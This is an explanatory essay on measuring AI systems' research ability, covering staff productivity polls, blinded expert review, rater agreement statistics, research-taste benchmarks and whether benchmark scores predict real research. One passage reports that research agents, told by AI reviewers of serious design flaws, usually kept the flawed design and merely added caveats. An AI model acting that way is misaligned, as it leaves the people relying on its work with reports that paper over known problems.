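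To see whether this could change which model people prefer, they invented four users with different levels of programming skill. A language model rewrote 100 standard programming problems as each user might have asked them. Model judges then compared two models' answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer passed the problem's tests, it won. Otherwise the winner depended on the user's preferences about things like clarity and tone.

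The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model from the same company.

| Invented user | Original problem | Rewritten for the user | Neutral rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 77% | 6% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 55% | 2% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 43% | 10% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 58% | 93% |

When given only the problem, GPT-5.1 tends to return a concise solution, while GPT-OSS-20B tends to return a long, tutor-like one that suits a beginner better. When the request makes clear who is asking, GPT-5.1 does much better with beginners, probably because it explains more. Neutral rewordings changed little, so the information about the user must have made the difference. Two careful testers could therefore prefer different models and both be right about their own needs.

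These users were invented, though, and the judges were models. Six graduate students checked a small sample and mostly agreed with the model judges on the original problems, but their results were inconclusive on the rewritten problems, which the reversals depend on. Itzhak and colleagues also mention in a footnote that they used vibe-testing to pick the models for analysing their public comparisons.

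### What impressions can catch

A fixed test measures only what its builders thought to include. A researcher who tries a model on a problem that came up this week is using a task that could not have been in its training data, and may notice a fault that no rubric lists.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found several such faults by reading the agents' records from the six-day test on two unpublished papers described earlier. The agents were told to get AI reviews of their drafts. When a review found a serious flaw in the research design, the agents usually kept the design and added caveats to the text. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. A benchmark builder could now write tests for both habits, but someone had to discover them first by reading the records.

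Reading the records also corrected some experts' expectations. Before the runs, the team asked twelve collaborators to predict what would happen. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Instead, the agents repaired rented processors that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments, and fixed every technical problem except one fault in the harness.

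### What goes wrong

Someone who tries 20 prompts and posts the two most impressive answers tells readers very little about the other 18. Usually nobody recorded those answers, so even the tester may misremember how often the model failed.

Formal review doesn't prevent selective reporting. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances, which misleads readers in the same way as reporting only an agent's best run.

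Unstated criteria also make expert impressions less reliable. "Better" can mean more accurate to one tester and easier to read to another, and a tester who hasn't written down a standard can change it after seeing the answers. Testers often judge by style instead, which can mislead them, as the polished but weak reports on ResearchClawBench show.

### The polls at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, drew partly on informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff estimated how much faster the newest internal model let them work. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports estimates of up to 12 times faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives about 12 as the average. These claims are very different, because if 12 was the highest estimate, the typical one could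 have been much lower.

According to Infobae, METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's. The thezvi blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as calling the staff's self-reports "challenging to interpret".

The second of METR's reasons is easy to illustrate. Suppose that programming takes up 60% of a researcher's week, that AI makes it 12 times faster, and that everything else takes as long as before. The week's work then takes

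0.4 + 0.6/12 = 0.45 weeks,

so the researcher is 2.2 times faster overall. An honest answer of 12 and METR's estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before could therefore both be right.

Earlier polls had similar problems. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that Anthropic's researchers put their productivity multiplier at a median of 2x with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and later at an average of 4x with Mythos. He doubts the multipliers were that large, partly because the heaviest AI users were more likely to respond. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, complains that outsiders couldn't tell what the 4x meant or how seriously Anthropic had run the survey.

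Companies sometimes rely on staff impressions for important decisions, and these impressions may be the main evidence left when a model has saturated the hard benchmarks. Anthropic argued in February that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had saturated most of the relevant tests.

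People can be wrong about whether a tool sped them up or slowed them down. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the results of a METR trial from early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards, the programmers estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had actually increased that time by 19%.

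Those tools are long out of date. When METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial, many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks AI now probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but says it can't establish by how much from its new data. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI made them 3 times faster at the median but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

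The trend in Anthropic's polls might be more informative than any single figure. If staff always overestimate by the same factor, the rise from 4 to 12 still means their productivity tripled. But the comparison is valid only if the same people answer the same question each time, which an informal poll doesn't ensure.

### Ideas that looked better than they were

Careful review by experts who don't know which work is AI-written might be more reliable than polls, which have no controls. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested this with research ideas about language models. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated ideas from an AI system above ideas from human researchers. The new study recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out, without telling them who or what had written it.

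They spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote short papers about the results. Then 58 expert reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from either, scored the finished work on scales from 1 to 10.

| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
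| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four scales. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but this result is less certain. If the 181 reviews are treated as independent, the AI ideas scored significantly lower on every scale except novelty. But reviews of the same project tend to agree, so it is safer to use one average score per idea, and with that method none of the final differences is significant.

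The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current models, so the study is weak evidence about the quality of AI ideas in late 2026. Its findings about reviewers are less likely to be out of date. Experts who read proposals without knowing their source consistently overrated one group. Scores before and after execution were weakly correlated in most cases, and for excitement about the AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Blinding removed prejudice about the author, but the reviewers still couldn't tell from a proposal whether the idea would work.

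### Agreement beyond chance

If two experts judge the same work and disagree, at least one of them is wrong, or they are judging different things. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which they give the same judgment, but some of those matches happen by chance.

Suppose that two graders compare 100 pairs of proposals, each pair with one from an AI and one from a human. Each grader prefers the AI's proposal in half of the pairs, and they make the same choice in 60. If both had tossed coins, they would still have agreed on about 50. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

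κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.2.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With only 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is 50% to 69%, so kappa could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.38.

Chance agreement depends on how often each grader chooses each option. If both graders preferred the AI in 80 of 100 pairs, they would agree on 68% of pairs by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). Agreement on 60 pairs would then be worse than chance, with a kappa of −0.25.

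Conference reviewing shows the same effect. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, so each committee must have accepted roughly 25%. If each had accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would have agreed on 62.5% of them, so 75% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.33.

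In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to raise agreement by changing how experts judge. They asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The study measured agreement between researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other, so a persuasive partner couldn't inflate it.

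| Judgements | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 0.06 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 0.36 |
| Final benchmark of 92 pairs | 77% | 0.54 |

The kappas follow from the agreement rates, since chance agreement is 50%. The improvement came from keeping only cases where a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion. Discussion alone didn't help, as agreement over all judgements was 49% afterwards. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale.

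Keeping only the pairs on which experts agree is a sensible way to build an answer key, but it changes what the benchmark measures. The remaining pairs are the clearest cases, while a research manager often has to choose between proposals on which experts disagree. The best model, Fable 5, matched the key on 60% of pairs, with an interval of roughly ten points either way.

Some of the disagreement may reflect haste. For every 15 proposals, the researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter in a forum thread on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The discussions revealed some simple misreadings, but also real disputes about whether particular techniques would work.

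### Can research taste be scored?

GeneBench-Pro tests research taste in the choices made within an analysis. TastyBench tried to test it in the choice of project, using how quickly papers gain citations as the answer key instead of expert judgment.

Its builders started with 200 papers from early 2024 about training language models by trial and error, and narrowed them down to 38 on improving reasoning, mathematics and coding. They ranked these by how fast they gained citations over their first 15 months. A language model summarised each paper's main idea without its results, and a judge model picked one idea from each pair it was shown. The builders turned these choices into a ranking with Elo, the chess rating system, and compared it with the citation ranking.

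Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at this. Longer summaries of the methods didn't help much. Gemini scored higher, at 0.525, when it could read the full introductions and methods, but those sections often discuss results.

The models may still have had some taste. Papers gain citations because they are useful, but also because they have famous authors or came out just before their topic became popular, and neither of these can be seen in a one-paragraph idea. The builders also left out papers with fewer than 20 citations, which removed the clearest failures and made the ranking harder to predict. With 38 papers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.32 to be distinguishable from zero, so the test could easily miss a modest ability.

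SnyderBench, from November 2026, used human judgement directly. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models, 15 times each, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral candidates and AI models then graded the proposals, each paired with a condensed version of a published paper by James Snyder, a leading political economist. They chose which design would answer its question more convincingly and, separately, which study would teach more about something important. Hall and Myers picked doctoral candidates who didn't know Snyder's work well, so that they wouldn't recognise it.

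Graders preferred GPT-4's designs 9% of the time. Almost all leading models released since January 2026 beat Snyder's papers on design, but most lost on the importance of the question.

The second result is hard to interpret, because the human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. This is compatible with a general preference for Snyder's questions. If two graders each prefer Snyder's question in 70% of pairs, and choose those pairs independently, they will agree 58% of the time and have a kappa of zero. A benchmark with such graders might show that models are worse on average, but it couldn't identify a model's best question.

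Hall and Myers wonder whether question quality in this field is a meaningful concept. A simpler explanation for disagreement between graders is that they value different things. Chagas-Bastos and Kristensen surveyed 820 scholars of international relations and found seven factors behind their judgements of research quality, including practical significance, rigour and challenge to existing knowledge. Asking which study "would teach us more" leaves each grader to decide how to weigh these factors.

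The result on design has limits too. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and methods for separating cause from effect have improved since then, so proposals that beat those papers would not necessarily beat what he would propose today. The models also saw summaries of 22 of his papers as examples of good taste. Finally, nobody carried out the proposals. Si and colleagues found that AI ideas lost most of their appeal once they were carried out, and a clever natural experiment is of little use if the data it needs don't exist.

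### Asking people who have done the work

Kirgis and colleagues tried to avoid the weakness of quick judgements by choosing graders who had spent months on the same question. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then grade the agent's version as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

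The first question was how a language model's persona is structured and how to control it. The second was how to detect when new data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for model fees and a separate allowance for processors. The first paper scored 2 out of 6 overall and the second 1, both clear rejections. The second paper's grader objected that the agent had tested a few signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no working signal existed.

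The authors could make that criticism with authority because they knew the question well. They could also recognise what was good, and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. A reviewer with only an hour might have missed both the problem and the resemblance.

But this depth meant giving up blinding. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way, which may have made other approaches look worse. They were also co-authors of the study. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, acknowledges that they are known for a particular position in the debate over how far AI can automate research. The team also helped the agents by extending the deadline by a day and asking them to rewrite papers that were almost unreadable.

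Anyone can check some of the evidence, because it doesn't depend on taste. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to automatic rejection. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model fees unspent. One paper cited 16 works and had no figures in the main text, while the human authors cited 52 works and had 15 figures there. These facts make it unlikely that the rejections were due only to prejudice.

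The AI reviews are weaker support. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, which matches the human verdict. But a reviewer that rejected everything would have matched it too, so a test of graders needs to include some good papers as well as bad ones. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the AI reviews were discerning.

Both papers were also empirical AI research, so other kinds of research might give different results. Repeating one of the questions with a different model and harness produced similar faults, which is some evidence that the faults didn't come from one particular harness. The team wants to study more papers with newer models. It could also ask outside specialists to grade the agent's paper and a human one without knowing which is which.

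### Impressions behind a precise score

Even a benchmark with a fixed scoring rule and an exact answer key can depend mostly on impressions, because someone has to choose the tasks.

Suppose that five colleagues at one laboratory write 100 tasks, five in each of 20 areas that they consider important. A system solves 60 of them, and the colleagues report 60.0%, with a confidence interval of 50% to 69%. That interval treats the tasks as independent. If results on tasks by the same author correlate at 0.1, because each author has favourite methods and habits of phrasing, the design effect is

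1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9.

The 100 tasks are then worth about 34, and the interval widens to 43% to 75%.

The choice of areas can matter as much. Suppose the system solves 80% of tasks in areas where answers are easy to check and 30% elsewhere. The colleagues chose 12 easy-to-check areas and eight others, which gives an overall score of 60%. Another team with equally good reasons might have chosen eight easy-to-check areas and 12 others, and reported 50%. No confidence interval accounts for this difference, because it comes from the colleagues' idea of what research is. Five tasks per area are also too few for a reader to reweight the areas precisely.

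*TASTE* acknowledges a similar dependence. Its labels come from ten researchers at one fellowship programme and one research centre, and a single model wrote all the proposals. Fable 5's 60% therefore measures how well it predicts this small group's preferences among one model's proposals. Researchers elsewhere might prefer different proposals, which would change Fable 5's score even if its ability to judge research stayed the same.

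### How to make judgement usable

Experts will have to judge some parts of research for as long as there is no answer key for them. Five steps make their judgements much more informative:

1. Choose the sample in advance. Decide which tasks, how many attempts and which comparisons to include before anyone sees an output, and draw the tasks at random from a larger list where possible. Si and colleagues also registered their hypotheses before the study.
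2. Hide the source. Put AI and human work in the same format and mix them. Style can still give the author away, so ask graders afterwards to guess which was which.
3. Write down the criteria. Separate questions, like SnyderBench's on design and importance, show where graders agree. Descriptions of what each grade means also help, and *TASTE* gave its graders these for the lowest and highest scores.
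4. Use several graders who work alone at first. Report their agreement beyond chance, and keep the original scores if they later discuss and revise them.
5. Report all the results, including failed runs, discarded comparisons and any help the system received.

Shadow evaluations can't reliably blind their expert graders, because the people who know a question best will usually recognise work that isn't theirs. Adding a second group of graders who know less about the question but are blind to the source would partly make up for this.

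The number of graders depends on how well they agree. If the correlation between two graders is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* graders is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

In the example with a kappa of 0.2, the correlation is also 0.2, because each grader chose each option half the time. Four such graders give a reliability of 0.5, and it takes 16 to reach 0.8. If clearer criteria raise the correlation to 0.5, four graders are enough to reach 0.8, which can save a lot of expert time.

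Adding graders averages out only the errors that differ between them. Si and colleagues' reviewers overrated the AI ideas on average, and a larger panel would only have estimated the same inflated average more precisely. The error became clear only after 43 people carried out the ideas.

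## Do high scores predict real research?

In the study by Si and colleagues, the AI system's ideas looked better than the human ones until researchers carried them out. Benchmark scores need a similar check against later results. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a result outside the test. A licensing office could measure a driving test's predictive validity by comparing drivers' scores with their accidents over the next few years.

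To test whether a benchmark's scores predict real research performance, evaluators would score a range of AI systems, observe the same systems doing real research, and check whether those with higher scores did better. They have to judge research performance independently of the benchmark, such as by how many of a system's results other researchers confirm or use.

A benchmark can rank systems correctly and still greatly overstate how often they complete real projects, so evaluators have to compare both its rankings and its success rates with results from real projects.

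A strong correlation is also easier to get than it seems, because newer models are better at almost everything. A useful benchmark should tell us more than a general index of model capability does. Let *x* be the benchmark score, *y* success at real research, and *z* the general index. The partial correlation between *x* and *y*, which removes what both share with *z*, is

(*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏*r*ᵧ𝓏) / √((1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²)).

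Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with research success. If the index has a correlation of 0.9 with the benchmark and 0.85 with research success, the partial correlation between the benchmark and research success, controlling for the index, is only 0.15, so the benchmark would add very little to a prediction based on the index.

### How little testing there has been

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance was unclear, so they introduced METR's time horizon, which expresses performance in human working time. This unit is easy to understand, but a four-hour horizon doesn't establish that a model can do four hours of a scientist's work.

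In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect wrote that convincing evaluations of autonomous research were still lacking. It tested 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun in 153 runs, some of them eight days long. But it doubted that methods developed in such a contest would be used to train real models, so the experiment doesn't settle whether high scores predict real research.

A few studies have checked part of the link between benchmark scores and real research. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) cites a finding that many code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be merged into the real project. The Decoder reports that in METR's own speedrun test, the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be integrated, though many weren't very original. Both checks compare a score with the judgement of someone responsible for the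 code, but neither shows whether systems with higher scores produce more work that people keep.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

The most detailed public data on AI systems doing real research come from OpenAI, which tracks how often coding agents succeed at tasks its research staff give them. The November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that between March and October the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

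The rates vary greatly by type of work. The table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, so some rows may overlap.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
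|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

A benchmark of tasks like those in the first row would give a very different forecast from a benchmark of tasks like those in the last row.

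OpenAI described its method in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), and has since updated the method. The tasks come from staff's ordinary sessions with coding agents. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI groups tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. The September analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and its chart of success over time left out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

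Leaving out uncertain outcomes could change the success rate a lot. Suppose the classifier can establish the outcome of 60 tasks out of 100, and the agent succeeded on 46% of those, or about 28. The success rate on all 100 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%, depending on the other 40. Some of the counted successes may also be false. TechRadar notes that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

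The mix of tasks can change too, and OpenAI warns that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. At the rates above, an agent whose tasks were half monitoring and half serving code would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring rose to four-fifths of the tasks, the same agent would succeed 68% of the time. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove this problem, because both kinds of work can take three hours. The bias could also go the other way, since OpenAI said in September that staff were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

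OpenAI also did not hold the budget fixed. The median researcher used just over $600 of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, so part of the rise in success may come from spending more on each task.

The data also cover some parts of research much better than others. OpenAI sorts agents' work into six phases: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In the September report, very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. Staff told OpenAI that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still came mainly from people. A high success rate in these logs is therefore evidence that agents are good at doing work that someone else has already chosen.

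OpenAI reported all of this itself. It selected the data, built the classifier and sells the agents, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The low figures for several kinds of work make it less likely that the company picked flattering numbers. But the monthly averages combine results from whichever models the staff were using, so they can't show whether a model's benchmark score predicted its success.

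### Naam's comparison

The technology writer Ramez Naam used these data in November to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside AI companies with the length METR's benchmark would suggest.

On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon had reached four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Naam estimates the horizon for newer models using a rule of thumb that it doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. From company data, he puts the real 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Google's data come from a similar chart, published for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, which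 implies roughly nine hours and six hours. The original *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, was off by a factor of more than 100.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

The factor of 33 comes from comparing a measurement with an extrapolation. METR has few tasks long enough to test the latest models, so the nine hours come from the rule of thumb. An error of five index points would double or halve the result. The two figures also differ in how human time was measured, which tasks were included and who chose the tasks.

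METR times people who are generally skilled but may never have seen the code before. Naam acknowledges that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time a specialist inside the company would need, a task that METR would call ten hours long could count as one hour at OpenAI, and the remaining gap might be as small as 3.3-fold, less than two doublings. If it estimates a newcomer's time, no correction is needed. To settle this, OpenAI would have to time people on a random sample of its tasks. Separately, Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's times come from a very small and biased sample of people.

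**Impossible tasks.** Staff sometimes give agents requests that are ambiguous or that nobody could complete, and this hurts an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. Take METR's curve with β = 1 and a true 50% horizon of four hours. If a share *q* of requests is impossible at every length, the length at which the agent succeeds with probability *s* is

*t* = 4 × ((1 − *q*)/*s* − 1) hours.

| Impossible requests | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
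|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 60 minutes |
| 10% | 3.2 hours | 30 minutes |
| 15% | 2.8 hours | 15 minutes |
| 20% | 2.4 hours | None |

Naam's 16-minute figure already includes an adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools, and he says the uncertainty in it doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But the exact figure is sensitive to small changes in that adjustment. In the table, raising the share of impossible requests from 10% to 15% halves the 80% horizon.

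**The level of success.** The same sensitivity affects the claim about growth. METR's curve can be fitted to OpenAI's two published length bands by treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale:

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The fit is rough, especially for the 80% horizon, which lies far below both bands. But it reproduces Naam's observation that the 80% horizon has hardly grown, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the doubling time of about four months on benchmarks. On this reading, agents got much better at long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones.

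The gap at 50% success also looks smaller. Naam cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that the best models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This appears to refer to 50% success, since Naam's ratio implies only nine hours at 80%. Thirty to 40 hours is 14 to 18 times as long as 133 minutes, and a tenfold difference in human time would explain most of that gap.

**Who chose the work.** METR picks tasks that a program can score. As Witkin notes, METR itself has said that, unlike real tasks, its tasks involve no other agents and rarely require conserving a limited resource or penalize mistakes. OpenAI's staff assign whatever they need done, which may depend on a colleague's half-finished code or an unstated preference. Agents should succeed less often on such work even when it takes a person equally long, so this part of the gap is real and supports Naam's case. But staff can also assign harder work as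 the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate and make growth look slower than on a fixed set of tasks.

Naam is right that a METR horizon is a poor guide to how long a task one can safely give an agent. The factor of 33 is much less certain, and the argument that real-world progress is slow depends heavily on choosing an 80% success rate. Someone who has to rely on each result without checking it should care about that rate, but a researcher who can quickly discard bad attempts may care more about 50%.

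### METR's harder-to-score tasks

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

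In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and didn't consider any of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Benchmark builders also favour these tasks because a program can check them, so training may raise benchmark scores faster than it raises the ability to choose a research direction. If so, a benchmark that predicted research success well for one generation of models may do so less well for the next.

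Naam credits METR with recognising the gap between benchmarks and real work and trying to close it. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations in which the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, called the more creative tasks a welcome change and said much more work was needed. The new tasks make METR's tests broader, but they don't yet show whether scores predict performance in real research. Designing an evaluation for METR's staff to score is still a test whose results need to be compared with real research.

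### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Progress in AI is another possible measure of real research. If AI systems are good at AI research, the companies that use them should improve their models faster. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, using internal data and about 15 interviews with key staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to the blogger Zvi, who quotes the report at length, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is a judgement, and the main measurement behind it is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate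 of 1.7, which rose when METR included unreleased models.

METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace had doubled, for example, it would have risen by only 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam attributes some of the acceleration to Anthropic catching up with its competitors, and also points to the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

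METR itself warned that the index covers easy-to-check tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The earlier rate may also have been unusually low, which would make later rates look fast by comparison. Epoch AI similarly warns that the acceleration it has measured across the industry may not extend beyond programming and mathematics.

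This investigation is weak evidence about predictive validity because its outcome, the index, is itself a set of benchmark scores. The result can't show that benchmark scores correspond to anything else. An independent outcome would be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a company needs to train a model of a given quality. METR had historical data on this, and a published series would let outsiders compare efficiency gains with the scores of the models that helped produce them.

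Outsiders can't do that at present. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to say how much access it had and which findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

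That may be a good reason for secrecy, but readers still can't verify METR's conclusion and have to rely on its judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR also criticised its host, finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. The lack of payment and the criticism both make METR's conclusion more credible.

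### A study that would link scores to results

An AI company could run a much better test using the requests its staff already make. A researcher would describe a task before knowing which model will do it, and software would assign the task at random to one of several models, all given the same harness and budget. Staff could still choose easy or hard work, but their choices couldn't favour one model over another. An outside organisation would score every model on the benchmark before the test began.

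The researcher would first record whether the work was usable, without learning which model had done it. Somebody would check after three months whether the team had kept the work, and after a year whether its conclusions had held up. Tasks with an unclear outcome would stay in the data as a separate category. People would also do a random sample of the tasks themselves, to put the company's and METR's estimates of human time on the same scale.

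The study would need many models. If ten models show a correlation of 0.6 between benchmark score and research success, the 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.89. With 30 models, it runs from 0.31 to 0.79. The sample should include several models of the same generation, because a mix of old and new models would produce a strong correlation for almost any benchmark. The analysis should also report the partial correlation and compare the success rate predicted from benchmark scores with the actual rate.

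Each model also needs enough tasks. Suppose the models' true success rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of ten points. With 20 tasks per model, chance would limit the correlation to about 0.67 even for a perfect benchmark. With 100 tasks, the limit would be 0.90. A company whose agents handle thousands of requests could easily reach 100 tasks per model.

Open-ended projects would cost far more. The shadow evaluations allowed each agent $3,000 in model fees. At that rate, testing 30 models on 20 projects each would cost up to $1.8 million, plus the cost of processors and expert graders. A smaller study could reveal a large gap between scores and success, but it couldn't show which benchmark predicts best. Public records could be a cheaper but less controlled check. In August, METR published a study of whether discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms had become more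 frequent since language models came into use. Such records usually can't show which system contributed what, so they are better for testing claims about the overall pace of research than for validating a particular benchmark.

By the time the one-year results arrive, most of the models in the study will be out of date. The relationship between scores and results may still hold for their successors, but developers keep changing how they train models, so at least a small version of the study would have to be repeated for each new generation.
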